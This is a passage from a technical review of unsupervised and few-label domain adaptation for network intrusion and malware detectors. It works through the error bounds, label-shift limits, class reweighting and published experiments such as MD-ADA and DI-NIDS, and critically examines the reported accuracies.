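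J also changes during training, because the bound applies to a fixed set of features and adversarial training keeps altering them. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, compared the bound on the raw inputs with the bound on extracted features. Fixing an extractor leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so the divergence is never higher than on the raw inputs, and J is never lower. Training can therefore lower the measurable part of the bound while raising J by more.

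### Crossed clusters

A small example shows how badly feature matching can fail. Suppose the source has 50 benign flows and 50 brute-force flows, which are rapid password guesses. The target has 50 benign flows and 50 Slowloris denial-of-service flows, which hold connections open. Benign traffic consists of long sessions on the source network and short lookups on the target network. An extractor that keeps only the distinction between short and long flows produces two clusters.

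| Cluster | Source flows | Target flows | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 brute-force | 50 benign | attack |
| Long | 50 benign | 50 denial-of-service | benign |

Each cluster holds as many source flows as target flows, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. But the classifier is right on all 100 source flows and wrong on all 100 target flows.

A correct matching, with benign flows in one cluster and both kinds of attack in the other, would also give zero label loss and leave the discriminator at chance, so no choice of adversarial weight favours it. Accuracy on held-out source data is 100% with either matching. Giving the discriminator the predicted class, as in CDAN, does not help because the classifier confidently predicts "attack" for the target's benign flows, so the discriminator compares them with the brute-force flows they already resemble.

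The bound still holds, but it gives no useful guarantee. Any verdict for either the short or the long cluster is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two domains' error rates always add up to 1. J is therefore 1 on these features, even if some other field in the flow records would have separated attacks from benign traffic in both domains.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample of the same type with a single input number. Before the transformation, one rule classifies both domains perfectly. Afterwards, the two feature distributions are identical, but J has risen from 0 to 1. Johansson and colleagues constructed a case with two input fields, each of which predicts the source labels perfectly and has the same distribution in both domains. One field also predicts every target label correctly,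 while the other gets every one wrong. No amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can show which is which.

The attack shares are equal in the crossed example, so the failure does not depend on label shift. The example does not show how often training ends up this way. Complete crossing is an extreme case, and an extractor that already places the target's benign traffic near the source's benign traffic has a good chance of placing the new attack near the old one. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial version, called collapse, in which a group that exists only in the target is matched to the wrong source group because alignment has to put it somewhere.

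### When attacks are more common in one domain

Under label shift, where the share of attacks differs between domains, even perfect alignment cannot give a classifier zero error in both. Suppose attacks make up 2.2% of the source and 18.2% of the target, as in one split of CICIDS2017. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them flags the same fraction of flows in both.

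If the classifier flags the same fraction p of flows in the source and the target, its two error rates cannot both be small. The number of flagged flows equals the number of attacks plus false alarms minus missed attacks, so p differs from the true attack rate by at most the error rate. The attack rate is 0.022 in the source and 0.182 in the target, so the source error is at least |p − 0.022| and the target error is at least |p − 0.182|. For any p, the two errors sum to at least 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

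With matched features, a classifier that is perfect on the source flags the same fraction of flows, p = 0.022, in both domains. Out of 10,000 target flows it flags 220, although 1,820 are attacks. Even if all 220 alarms are correct, recall is 12% and F1 is 2 × 220 / (220 + 1,820), or about 0.22. Raising p enough to reach a target F1 of 0.90 means flagging at least 14.9% of flows in each domain, which causes false alarms on at least 12.7% of source traffic.

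The same calculation for three of the public datasets, using their approximate attack shares in the NetFlow versions, gives these limits.

| Pair of datasets | Attack shares | Smallest possible sum of error rates | Highest F1 on one when perfect on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 and CIC-2018 | 4% and 12% | 8 points | 0.50 |
| CIC-2018 and ToN-IoT | 12% and 64% | 52 points | 0.32 |
| UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT | 4% and 64% | 60 points | 0.12 |

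These figures illustrate the limit but do not explain any particular experimental result. In practice, training never reaches exact invariance, and classifiers make some errors on the source domain.

The limit depends on the attack rates in the training batches, which may differ from those in the recordings. Balancing the source batches, which helps when attacks are rare, therefore changes the limit. If attacks make up half of the source batch but 18.2% of the target batch, a classifier that is perfect on the source flags half of the target traffic. Its F1 on the target is at most 0.53, and at least 32% of its verdicts there are wrong. Balancing the target batches as well would remove the limit, but that requires target labels.

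Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. When the distance between the source and target label distributions is larger than the distance between the feature distributions, the two error rates sum to at least half the square of the difference between those distances. With exactly invariant features and attack rates of 2.2% and 18.2%, this comes to about 2.8 points, much weaker than the 16 points from counting flags. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible, but it also covers features that are only partly aligned and separate source and target encoders, as in ADDA. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to CDAN and to any number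 of classes.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four transfers between digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations, then declined slowly while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline fits the theory, although other differences between the datasets could contribute.

The newest positive guarantee relies on assumptions that rule out the problem. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train an extractor on unlabelled data from both domains, freeze it, and fit a classifier on source labels. They prove that the classifier's target error approaches the best achievable as the data grow. The proof assumes that the features have the same distribution in both domains and that a given feature value implies the same class probabilities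 in both. Together these assumptions mean that the attack rate is also the same, but a discriminator can check only the first.

The main result also requires a discouraging amount of data for flow records. With 43 input fields, ten features and the mildest smoothness condition, the number of unlabelled flows must grow roughly as the number of labelled flows raised to the power 9.3. For 1,000 labelled flows, this means about 10²⁸ unlabelled ones, ignoring constants. The result shows which quantities matter, but it does not guarantee how well any real detector will work.

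### Information that the extractor discards

Johansson and colleagues trace part of the hidden error to features that are not invertible, meaning that different inputs can produce the same features. Suppose type A flows are always attacks and type B flows are always benign in both domains. The source has 90 A flows and 10 B flows, and the target has 10 and 90. If the extractor gives A and B the same features, a flow with those features has a 90% probability of being an attack in the source and 10% in the target. This difference appears because the extractor merged the two types, even though the labelling rule for the original flows is the same in both domains.

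Johansson and colleagues' bound on target error has three parts. The first is the error on source data reweighted to resemble the target. The second measures how much of the target lies where source data are scarce. The third is the extra target error caused by lost information, which is zero for invertible features but can't be measured without target labels. They suggest limiting this third part with a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to rebuild the input from the features. This works against alignment, because features that can rebuild a record's time-to-live value can also reveal which network the record came from.

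Their experiments suggest that the main problem is sometimes the source classifier rather than information lost from the features. They trained DANN on handwritten digits and progressively removed digit classes from the target but not the source. Error rose steadily as classes disappeared. With digits on photographic backgrounds as the target, DANN helped while the label shift was small but eventually did no better than a source-only model. When they froze DANN's features and fitted a new classifier on target labels, it performed almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features still held the information needed to recognise the digits, but the source classifier assigned them to the wrong classes.

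### Leaving part of the difference in place

One reply to these limits is that training does not reach exact invariance in practice, because the adversarial weight is finite and some difference between the domains survives. If the classifier flags a fraction p_S of the source and p_T of the target, the counting argument shows that the two error rates must sum to at least the gap in attack rates minus the gap between p_S and p_T. This minimum is smaller than the one under exact invariance. For example, if attacks make up 2.2% of the source and 18.2% of the target, a classifier that flags those same fractions can be perfect on both.

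A discriminator can use such a classifier's output to help tell the domains apart. If it guesses "target" for every flagged flow and "source" for every other, it is right 58% of the time when both domains are equally represented, because the classifier flags 18.2% of target flows and leaves 97.8% of source flows unflagged (½ × (0.182 + 0.978) = 0.58). Between UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT the figure is 80%. Training that pushes the discriminator's accuracy below this level must introduce detection errors, so the right stopping point depends on the target's attack rate, which the operator usually does not know.

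Partial invariance also assumes that the remaining difference between the source and target features is the useful one. The adversarial loss treats all differences alike, so an extractor might just as easily keep a timing quirk of the source network and drop the difference in attack rates. In Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, target accuracy peaked during training, and training could have stopped there, but finding the peak requires target labels.

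Johansson and colleagues propose a looser goal than equal distributions. The source only needs to contain enough examples of everything that occurs in the target, in whatever proportions. Under that criterion, a target is not penalized for having eight times as many attacks of a familiar kind as the source. This assumes that every kind of target flow resembles some kind of source flow, which may not hold for a truly new attack type.

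### Reweighting by class

A more direct remedy is to correct the class proportions before aligning the features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each source sample by its class's share of the target divided by that class's share of the source. With the rates above, a source attack gets a weight of 18.2/2.2 = 8.3 and a benign flow gets 81.8/97.8 = 0.84. The weighted source then has 18.2% attacks, and the extractor can match it to the target without forcing the classifier into errors.

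Luo and Ren (2024) proved in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that plain alignment, which matches the overall feature distributions, cannot also match them class by class if the class shares differ between domains and no class's feature distribution is a combination of the others'. For example, if two domains have identical attack clusters and identical benign clusters but in different proportions, their overall distributions differ.

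Estimating the weights requires no target labels. Suppose a detector catches 75% of source attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign source flows. If each class has the same feature distribution in both domains, those two rates also hold in the target. When the detector flags 14.5% of target flows, the target's attack rate must be (0.145 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01), or 18.2%. With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of predicted against true classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve for the weights by constrained optimisation because inverting an estimated matrix is numerically unstable.

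The method assumes that features match within each class, that the confusion matrix is invertible (it isn't if the detector flags attacks and benign flows equally often), and that every target class occurs in the source. The first assumption is the fragile one for security data. If the target's attacks are of a new type and the detector catches only 20% of them, it flags about 4.5% of target flows. The formula then gives an attack rate of 4.7%, the weight on source attacks is 2.1 instead of 8.3, and 13.5 of the 16 points of unavoidable error remain. With the crossed clusters, the detector flags half of each domain, so every weight comes out as 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

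Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that when the assumption about matching features holds, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest error rate on any one source class. This bound is loose for the detector above, at 50 points when the actual errors sum to about 7. The researchers' reweighted versions of DANN and CDAN outperformed the originals on image tasks, with the largest gains where class shares differed most between source and target.

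*Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) balances the source batches and corrects the predictions on target data to favour classes that are more common in the target than in the source. The correction is deliberately cautious and changes only borderline predictions. If attacks make up 2.2% of source flows and 18.2% of target flows, it lowers the probability needed to call a flow an attack from 0.50 to about 0.45.

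None of this covers a class missing from the source, whose weight would require dividing by zero. Merging all attacks into one class avoids the division, but the source still has no examples of the missing attack type. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) derives an error bound for domains that share only some of their classes.

Ying and colleagues study a more structured case of a missing group. Each sample has a label and a recorded background, such as a waterbird or landbird photographed over water or land, and the source has no waterbirds over water. It does have landbirds over water, which helps to work out what else the target's water pictures contain. Their method beat baselines that ignored the missing group. It assumes that each combination looks the same in both domains. For network traffic, this would require benign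 web traffic on the new network to look like benign web traffic on the old one, which it often does not.

### A few target labels

Target labels are the only direct evidence about J. One confirmed denial-of-service flow would expose the crossed clusters. In the label-shift example, where the classifier catches at most 12% of target attacks, ten confirmed attacks would include about nine misses on average. Ha and Chen (2025) stress in *When few labeled target data suffice* that without target labels there is no straightforward way to notice that alignment has failed.

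Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound for weighing a few target labels against many source labels. It has a threshold of about c/A² target examples, where c measures the classifier's capacity (roughly its number of adjustable weights, if it is linear) and A combines ½d, J and a sampling term. Above that threshold, any amount of source data makes the bound worse, because the source's bias outweighs the benefit of more examples.

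For a linear classifier on 1,600 word counts with A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled target examples. For a linear detector on 43 flow features with the same A, it is about 86. The formula omits constants, so these figures indicate scale at best. A larger J lowers the threshold, so source data stop being useful sooner when the new attacks have little in common with the old.

Below the threshold, it is best to train on a mixture of source and target examples. With 500 target and 10,000 source examples in the word-count setting, the formula gives the target examples 14% of the total weight, about three times their share of the data. When Ben-David and colleagues varied this weight for clothing reviews, the value that minimised the bound also gave low test error. They had to assume that J was negligible. That assumption is reasonable for reviews but doubtful for new attacks.

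According to Ha and Chen, whether a few target labels are enough depends on how many directions the shift affects, rather than on how many features the data have. If two networks differ only in a few timing fields, a model can learn the shared structure from plentiful source and unlabelled target data, and needs target labels only to learn the small correction. If the shift can be arbitrary, a few target labels are not enough, even with unlimited source and unlabelled target data.

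Since an operator rarely knows which kind of shift has occurred, Ha and Chen fine-tune several models, each adapted under a different assumption, and pick the one that performs best on a small labelled target set. The penalty for choosing among the models grows only with the logarithm of their number. The proofs cover linear models with squared loss in which the label causes the features. This direction suits attacks, which produce the traffic that the detector reads, but the proofs do not extend to neural networks that classify flows.

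## Adapting with a few labelled examples of the new attack

In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, the features are fixed and target labels serve only as extra training data. In adversarial training, target labels also shape the features, because the label loss covers labelled target flows as well as source flows. The loss therefore penalises an alignment that places a confirmed attack among benign traffic.

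### How labels rule out a wrong alignment

In the crossed-clusters example, the extractor grouped each domain's attacks with the other domain's benign flows, and nothing in training without target labels favoured the correct grouping.

Suppose an analyst labels ten target flows, five of each class, and the program averages their label loss separately from that of the source flows. In the crossed arrangement, each cluster holds source flows of one class and labelled target flows of the other, with equal total weight. The classifier does best by predicting a 50% chance of attack everywhere, which gives a loss of 0.693 on the source and 0.693 on the target, or 1.386 in total. The correct arrangement still has a loss of zero, so the two are no longer tied.

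There is good reason to give the target labels their own weight. If the program instead pools the ten labelled flows with 10,000 source flows in one average, the penalty for the crossed arrangement is only 0.008, because the classifier can treat the ten flows as rare exceptions. That penalty is about 175 times smaller than with separate weighting, and it may be too weak to move an extractor that starts near the wrong arrangement.

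Even a well-weighted label constrains only the flows that the extractor represents similarly to the labelled flow. A flexible network can move ten labelled flows into the right cluster and leave thousands of similar unlabelled flows in the wrong one.

The labels also have to include the new attacks. If 2% of flows are attacks and an analyst labels 100 flows at random, there is a 13% chance that none is an attack. Useful labels therefore usually come from investigated incidents. If the target has ten equally common new attack types and the analyst has confirmed 20 attacks, on average about one type has no label.

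### From fine-tuning to adversarial training

The simplest way to use a few target labels is fine-tuning, which continues to train an existing model on them. In *Overcoming the Lack of Labeled Data*, Singla, Bertino and Verma (2019) compared two intrusion detectors, one trained on a source dataset and then fine-tuned on the target, and the other trained from scratch on the target. The fine-tuned detector was much better at identifying new attacks when there was relatively little target data. Li and colleagues note in their security survey that fine-tuning does not apply directly when the source and target have different features, because the network's first layer expects a fixed set of inputs.

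Singla, Bertino and Verma then turned to adversarial training. *Preparing Network Intrusion Detection Deep Learning Models with Minimal Data* (2020) proposes a method for a target dataset with few labels that works whether or not the source and target datasets have the same features.

*Adversarial Domain Adaptation Learning for Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Based Military Solutions*, funded by the US and British military research programme DAIS, describes a small network. Its extractor has three fully connected layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons. Each layer is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs within a batch, and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The 16 final numbers go to a softmax layer, which turns them into class probabilities, and to the discriminator, which has the same three layers and ends in a softmax over the two domains.

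With 41 inputs per flow, the extractor's fully connected layers have 5,296 adjustable weights, while the two-class softmax on top has only 34. A hundred labelled flows are far too few to set 5,296 weights reliably, but they may be enough to correct the last 34 if training on the source data has already produced useful features. Fine-tuning and adversarial adaptation both depend on those features. Fine-tuning usually drops the source data after the first stage, whereas adversarial training keeps using them and pulls the target's features towards the source's.

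The discriminator also needs target data. It has about 3,700 weights, so if the only target data are the few labelled flows, it can memorise them instead of learning how the two networks differ. Adding unlabelled target flows solves this problem without more labelling, because the discriminator needs no attack labels.

Singla and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, they split the attack classes of UNSW-NB15 between source and target, so the target's attack types were absent from the source. In the second, they used NSL-KDD as the source and UNSW-NB15 as the target. These datasets have different features and were recorded more than a decade apart.

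According to DAIS, adversarial adaptation was more accurate in both settings than either fine-tuning or a model with no transfer. Neither the project page nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the advantage or the number of labels needed. The abstract says only that the models were highly accurate with a "significantly small" number of labelled target samples.

The first setting is the closest to a new attack on a familiar network, and it is easier than adapting to a new network. Benign traffic on both sides comes from the same testbed, so its features should overlap without any adaptation. Once the benign flows match, the new attacks have little to align with except the old attacks, and the crossed arrangement becomes unlikely. A new network lacks this advantage because its benign traffic differs too.

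Li and colleagues also write in their survey that most studies of this kind, including this one, assumed that the source and target contain the same classes. Merging all attacks into one class nominally meets this condition, even when the source and target contain different attack types. The resulting detector can flag a new attack but has no separate label for it.

### Sharing source data without revealing it

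Adversarial training needs the source data, and a company may refuse to share recordings of its own traffic. Singla and Bertino (2022) proposed a version for two organisations in *DP-ADA*. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the first organisation trains a GAN on its labelled traffic and shares only the trained model. The second uses that model to generate synthetic source data, then adapts from that data to a small labelled dataset from its own network.

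Training adds noise to the gradients of the GAN's discriminator, which limits how much any single record can influence the shared model, and a number called epsilon expresses that limit. DAIS's *Privacy-Preserving Learning Techniques Based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, an earlier description of the approach, reports good accuracy at an epsilon of about 0.98, just under the recommended maximum of 1. At that value, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about 2.7. The noise also distorts the synthetic data, so the adaptation step has to compensate for that distortion as well as the difference between the networks.

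### Source and target with different features

A discriminator can compare source and target data only if both have the same number of features. When the datasets record different fields, researchers either convert the inputs to a common format before training or let the network learn the conversion.

#### Reducing both to a common size

Singla and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), according to a later paper that extends their design, Bhardwaj, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the lack of labeled data*. PCA finds the directions in which a dataset varies most and describes each record by its position along the first few of them. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) sets out the procedure for two networks with different fields. The program first standardises every field within its own domain,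 subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then computes a separate projection for each domain,

z_s = W_sᵀ x_s and z_t = W_tᵀ x_t,

where x_s and x_t are the standardised records and W_s and W_t are the projection matrices. Both outputs have the same length d, which is much smaller than either original number of fields.

PCA can give source and target vectors the same length, but the same position may hold different information in each. It ranks directions only by how much they vary within one dataset, so the first number might describe traffic volume in the source and packet timing in the target. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so high values could mean long flows in one domain and short flows in the other. An extractor can still align the two distributions, but it may not match attacks in one domain with attacks in the other. Target labels therefore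 matter even more here than when the datasets share the same fields. PCA also ignores the class labels, so it can discard a field that separates a rare attack from benign traffic but varies little overall.

Standardising each domain separately also causes problems under label shift. Suppose a field is 0 for every benign flow and 1 for every attack in both domains, so a single rule would classify every flow correctly. If attacks make up 2% of the source, its benign flows standardise to −0.14 and its attacks to 7.0. If attacks make up 64% of the target, its benign flows standardise to −1.33 and its attacks to 0.75. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the source classes, at 3.4, misses every attack in the target.

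#### Keeping shared fields or filling in missing ones

Another option is to keep the original fields and choose a rule for those that appear in only one dataset. Chizari, Khan Ali Mirza and colleagues (2026) compared two such rules in *Closed-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation for IoT Intrusion Detection*. One keeps only the fields that the datasets share, and the other keeps every field and fills missing numeric fields with zeros.

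Their target was Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected and industrial devices. It shares 22 usable fields with CICIDS2017, compared with 34 under the filling rule. When they used CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 together as sources, only 14 shared fields remained, compared with 36 under the filling rule.

Filling in zeros lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, by about 0.05 to 0.06 when there was one source dataset. It also lowered the score when the two sources were CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. With CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, it raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04, probably because 14 fields were too few to begin with.

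Zero-filling has a drawback for the plain domain-adversarial network, which was not among the adaptation methods in that comparison. If a field is zero in every source flow but varies in the target, the discriminator can use it to tell the domains apart. To fool the discriminator, the extractor has to suppress that field, even if it is useful for detecting attacks on the target network.

#### Giving each dataset its own encoder

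A network can also learn the conversion. Each dataset gets its own encoder, sized to that dataset's inputs, and all the encoders produce outputs of the same length, which feed a shared network. Training updates the encoders along with the rest of the model, so labelled examples of the target attack can correct the conversion, which a fixed PCA projection does not allow.

Varghese and Taghiyarrenani (2025), in *Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks with Domain-Adaptive Multi-Modal Learning*, built such a detector, using the maximum mean discrepancy instead of a discriminator to align the encoder outputs. They created a mismatch between four datasets with the same 77 fields by drawing a random subset of the fields for each. The baseline was a separate classifier for each dataset, trained on that dataset's subset.

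With ten fields each from CICIDS2017 and CIC-2018, accuracy rose from 79% to 86% on the first and from 91% to 93% on the second. The largest gain was on ANDMAL2017, a dataset of Android malware traffic, where accuracy rose from 57% to 87% when the model also trained on CIC-2018. In one pairing, with the SDN20 dataset, accuracy on ANDMAL2017 fell to 66%, below its baseline, while accuracy on SDN20 improved.

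Attacks make up 15.5% of ANDMAL2017, so a detector that never raises an alarm would be about 84.5% accurate. The 30-point gain therefore brought accuracy to only about two points above that level. In the version of CICIDS2017 that Varghese and Taghiyarrenani used, 79.7% of records are attacks, so the baseline's 79% is no better than flagging everything. The improvement to 86% is more convincing because a detector could not reach it by giving every record the same label.

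These experiments also had far more labels than a security team would have for a new attack. Both datasets were fully labelled, and the smallest sample in the reduced-data tests had about 10,000 records. The results support using private encoders for mismatched fields, but they do not show how the encoders perform with a few dozen labels.

### Malware images

Bhardwaj and colleagues combined private encoders with a discriminator in MD-ADA, a malware detector based on the design of Singla and colleagues. Their main objection to Singla's design was that PCA loses information. MD-ADA treats a program file as a grayscale image, with each byte setting the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 255. Related malicious programs often share code, which gives their images similar textures.

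Each domain has its own convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. Its three convolutional layers, followed by fully connected ones, convert the image into 512 numbers. A shared extractor processes these numbers and passes its output to a classifier, which predicts malware or benign, and to a discriminator, which predicts the domain. The adversarial part changes only the target's features and leaves the source distribution fixed, much as in ADDA.

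The test with matching features used Malevis, a collection of images of benign programs and of malware from 25 families. Bhardwaj and colleagues put 15 families in the source (5,814 images) and the other ten in the target (3,875 images), with half of the benign images in each. In a second test, Malevis was the source and the target was 1,099 images based on Microsoft's malware data on Kaggle.

The baseline in both tests was the image network ResNet-50. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on the source and then fine-tuned only its last two layers on the target images. The table gives accuracy on the target, in per cent.

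| Target images used in training | Malevis: fine-tuned | Malevis: MD-ADA | Microsoft: fine-tuned | Microsoft: MD-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.0 | 86.5 | 43.0 | 68.0 |
| 500 | 72.0 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| 1,000 | 76.2 | 88.1 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 1,099 | – | – | 75.9 | 83.2 |
| 3,500 | 83.5 | 89.3 | – | – |

MD-ADA's lead on Malevis fell from 27.5 points with 100 target images to 5.8 points with 3,500, as one would expect if adaptation compensates for missing labels.

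But the Malevis target is mostly malware. Benign images make up about 13% of the whole collection, so the target would be about 84% malware under the split that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe. A classifier that called every image malware would then be about 84% accurate, close to MD-ADA's 86.5% and well above the fine-tuned network's 59%. If malware is the positive class, it would also have an F1 of about 0.91, higher than MD-ADA's best of 0.875. Much of MD-ADA's lead at 100 images may therefore reflect an unusually weak baseline.

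MD-ADA and the ResNet-50 baseline are also different networks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues trained all of MD-ADA's layers but froze most of the baseline's. They did not report results for MD-ADA without its discriminator, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from adversarial training.

Another problem with the best score on the Microsoft images is that the run trained on all 1,099 target images, which left no separate images for testing. Accuracy was 77.6% with 1,000 images, and a gain of 5.6 points from 99 more is suspicious. The 77.6% is the safer figure to compare with the 74.2% for fine-tuning.

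Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two more tests on tables of features instead of images, but the accuracies reported for them in the paper's abstract need correcting. The abstract gives 99.29% on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs with 2,381 features each, and 90.12% on CIC-MalMem-2022, a set of 55-feature records described there as the target. In the paper's detailed results, both figures are accuracies on the source.

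| Source | Target | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Target F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 90,000 samples | BODMAS, 44,435 samples | 99.29 | 95.07 | 0.900 |
| BODMAS, 134,435 samples | CIC-MalMem-2022, 58,596 samples | 90.12 | 87.14 | 0.876 |

Target data was not scarce in either test, and Bhardwaj and colleagues reported no fine-tuning score for either. The first test sampled its source and target data from the same collection, so the two should have differed little before any adaptation. Oddly, accuracy was four points lower on the target.

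The second test is more informative because the two datasets have no common feature format, and its 87% accuracy is well above the 50% that always predicting the same class would get on evenly split data. The result shows that private encoders can feed very different records into one classifier, but a comparison with a model trained on the CIC-MalMem-2022 labels alone would be needed to show that the BODMAS data helped.

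### What the same labels achieve on their own

Chizari and colleagues included that missing comparison for network traffic. For every adapted model, they trained a second model on only the same labelled target flows. The target was again Edge-IIoTset, with five classes (normal traffic, scanning, two kinds of denial of service, and exploits or password abuse), 100,000 unlabelled training flows and 200,000 test flows. They tried 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 target labels and repeated every run with 20 random seeds.

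The eight set-ups combined four choices of source data with the two rules for missing fields. Set-ups with one source dataset used the adaptation method GGA, which aligns the domains as graphs. Those with two used JSTN, which transfers class information from several sources and refines pseudo-labels, the labels that a model assigns to unlabelled flows. The table counts the set-ups in which each approach had the higher macro-F1. A tie is a difference of at most 2% of the gap between the source-only model and a model trained on all the target labels.

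| Target labels | Adaptation better | Tie | Target labels alone better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Most of GGA's improvement over the source-only model came from the labels themselves. With CICIDS2017 as the source and shared fields, the source-only model had a macro-F1 of 0.558, and GGA raised it to 0.855 with 2,000 labels. Training on those labels alone gave 0.829, so the source data contributed about 0.03 of the gain. With 20,000 labels, GGA reached 0.885 and the labels alone 0.901. In the worst case, with UNSW-NB15 as the source and zero-filled fields, GGA scored below the labels alone at every label budget, with 0.731 against 0.778 at 2,000 labels.

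The choice of source mattered as much as the number of labels. Adaptation was ahead at both 2,000 and 10,000 labels only when it used CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD as sources with shared fields. NSL-KDD derives from a 1999 competition, so an old dataset can evidently still help if its classes and fields fit the target.

The adapted models may have performed worse partly because they were neural networks. The models trained on target labels alone used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is strong on tabular data. An operator choosing between them would be right to compare the final scores, but this comparison does not isolate the value of the source data.

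Even the smallest label set here, with 2,000 labels, is large for a new attack. An analyst might have confirmed only 50 flows of a new denial-of-service tool, and source data should help most when labels are that scarce. The MD-ADA experiments come closer, with 100 target images, but they don't include a model trained on those images alone for comparison.

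## Adaptation with no target labels on network traffic

Without target labels, training can align the target's attacks with the source's benign traffic. The outcome depends largely on how similar the two domains were before training. The published experiments range from adapting to a new attack on a single testbed to adapting between two unrelated networks with different attacks.

### New attacks on one power-grid testbed

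A smart grid is a power network whose relays, sensors and control rooms communicate over data links, which attackers can exploit. *Domain-Adversarial Transfer Learning for Robust Intrusion Detection in the Smart Grid* (Zhang and Yan, 2019) uses data from a University of Alabama in Huntsville and Oak Ridge National Laboratory testbed that connects real devices to a simulation. The two attacks in its experiments are data injection, in which the attacker falsifies measurements to imitate a fault, and remote tripping command injection, in which the attacker disconnects a power line by ordering a relay to open a circuit breaker.

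In four cases, the source contained one of these attacks and the target contained the other or both. In two more cases, both domains contained command injection, but against different relays. Zhang and Yan compared six standard classifiers with and without domain-adversarial training. The table gives target accuracy (%) for two of these classifiers when the attack type changed.

| Source attack | Target attack | Neural network, unadapted | Neural network, adapted | Random Forest, unadapted | Random Forest, adapted |
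|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data injection | Command injection | 83.0 | 84.5 | 51.4 | 88.2 |
| Data injection | Both | 86.5 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 95.2 |
| Command injection | Data injection | 81.7 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| Command injection | Both | 85.9 | 87.6 | 83.0 | 90.0 |

All six classifiers improved in all four cases, by 12 percentage points on average. Zhang and Yan report that the method also worked when the relay changed.

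The neural network gained the least from adaptation, between 1.3 and 1.9 points. That is probably the best estimate of what the discriminator added, because a domain-adversarial network without its discriminator is an ordinary neural network. The other classifiers presumably took the adapted network's features as input instead of the raw measurements, so part of their larger gains may come from using learned features rather than from adaptation. The adapted Random Forest was the best classifier in every case, beating the best unadapted classifier, always the neural network, by 3 to 9 points.

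Zhang and Yan's poster does not report the class shares, so it is unclear how far these accuracies exceed what always predicting the more common class would achieve. The setting is also favourable because the source and target data for normal operation came from the same testbed, much as they did when Singla and colleagues divided the attacks of UNSW-NB15 between the two domains.

Changing electricity demand causes a different kind of shift, because readings that are normal in the evening may be suspicious at night. Layeghy and colleagues report that the same two researchers studied this in 2020, using normal operating data from New England's grid and false measurements synthesised on a standard model of a small power network. Conventional detectors failed when demand changed over the day, and adversarial training improved detection. The attack type stayed the same while demand changed, which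 fits the assumptions of domain adaptation much better than a new attack type does.

### How DI-NIDS works

DI-NIDS addresses a harder problem, in which both the network and the attacks differ. Layeghy and colleagues built it in five steps.

1. They took the NetFlow versions of UNSW-NB15 (2.4 million flows) and CIC-2018 (18.9 million flows), which share 43 features, and merged all attack types into one class.
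2. They trained a domain-adversarial network with gradient reversal on labelled source flows and unlabelled target flows. Its extractor reduces the 43 fields to ten features.
3. They set aside the label classifier and the discriminator and kept the extractor.
4. They fitted a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a model of normal traffic, to the extracted source features.
5. They passed the target flows through the extractor and let the one-class SVM decide which were outliers, and therefore attacks.

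A one-class SVM maps the training flows into a high-dimensional space and looks for a boundary that separates most of them from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. It classifies new flows on the origin's side of the boundary as outliers and the rest as normal. The setting ν caps the share of training flows that may fall on the origin's side (5% for ν = 0.05), so it roughly sets the false alarm rate on traffic that resembles the training data. Layeghy and colleagues list the settings of their neural networks and tree models but not the value of ν.

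They replaced the label classifier because adaptation with a supervised classifier detected attacks poorly in their experiments. They attribute this to class imbalance, since most adaptation methods assume classes of similar size. Another good reason is that the attacks differ between the two datasets. A boundary between UNSW-NB15's attacks and its benign traffic may be of little use against the attacks in CIC-2018, whereas a model of normal traffic needs no examples of attacks. It does need normal traffic to look alike on both networks, which the adversarial step is meant to achieve.

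Source labels still matter in DI-NIDS because the label loss helps shape the ten features. The method also needs unlabelled traffic from the target network before it can work there.

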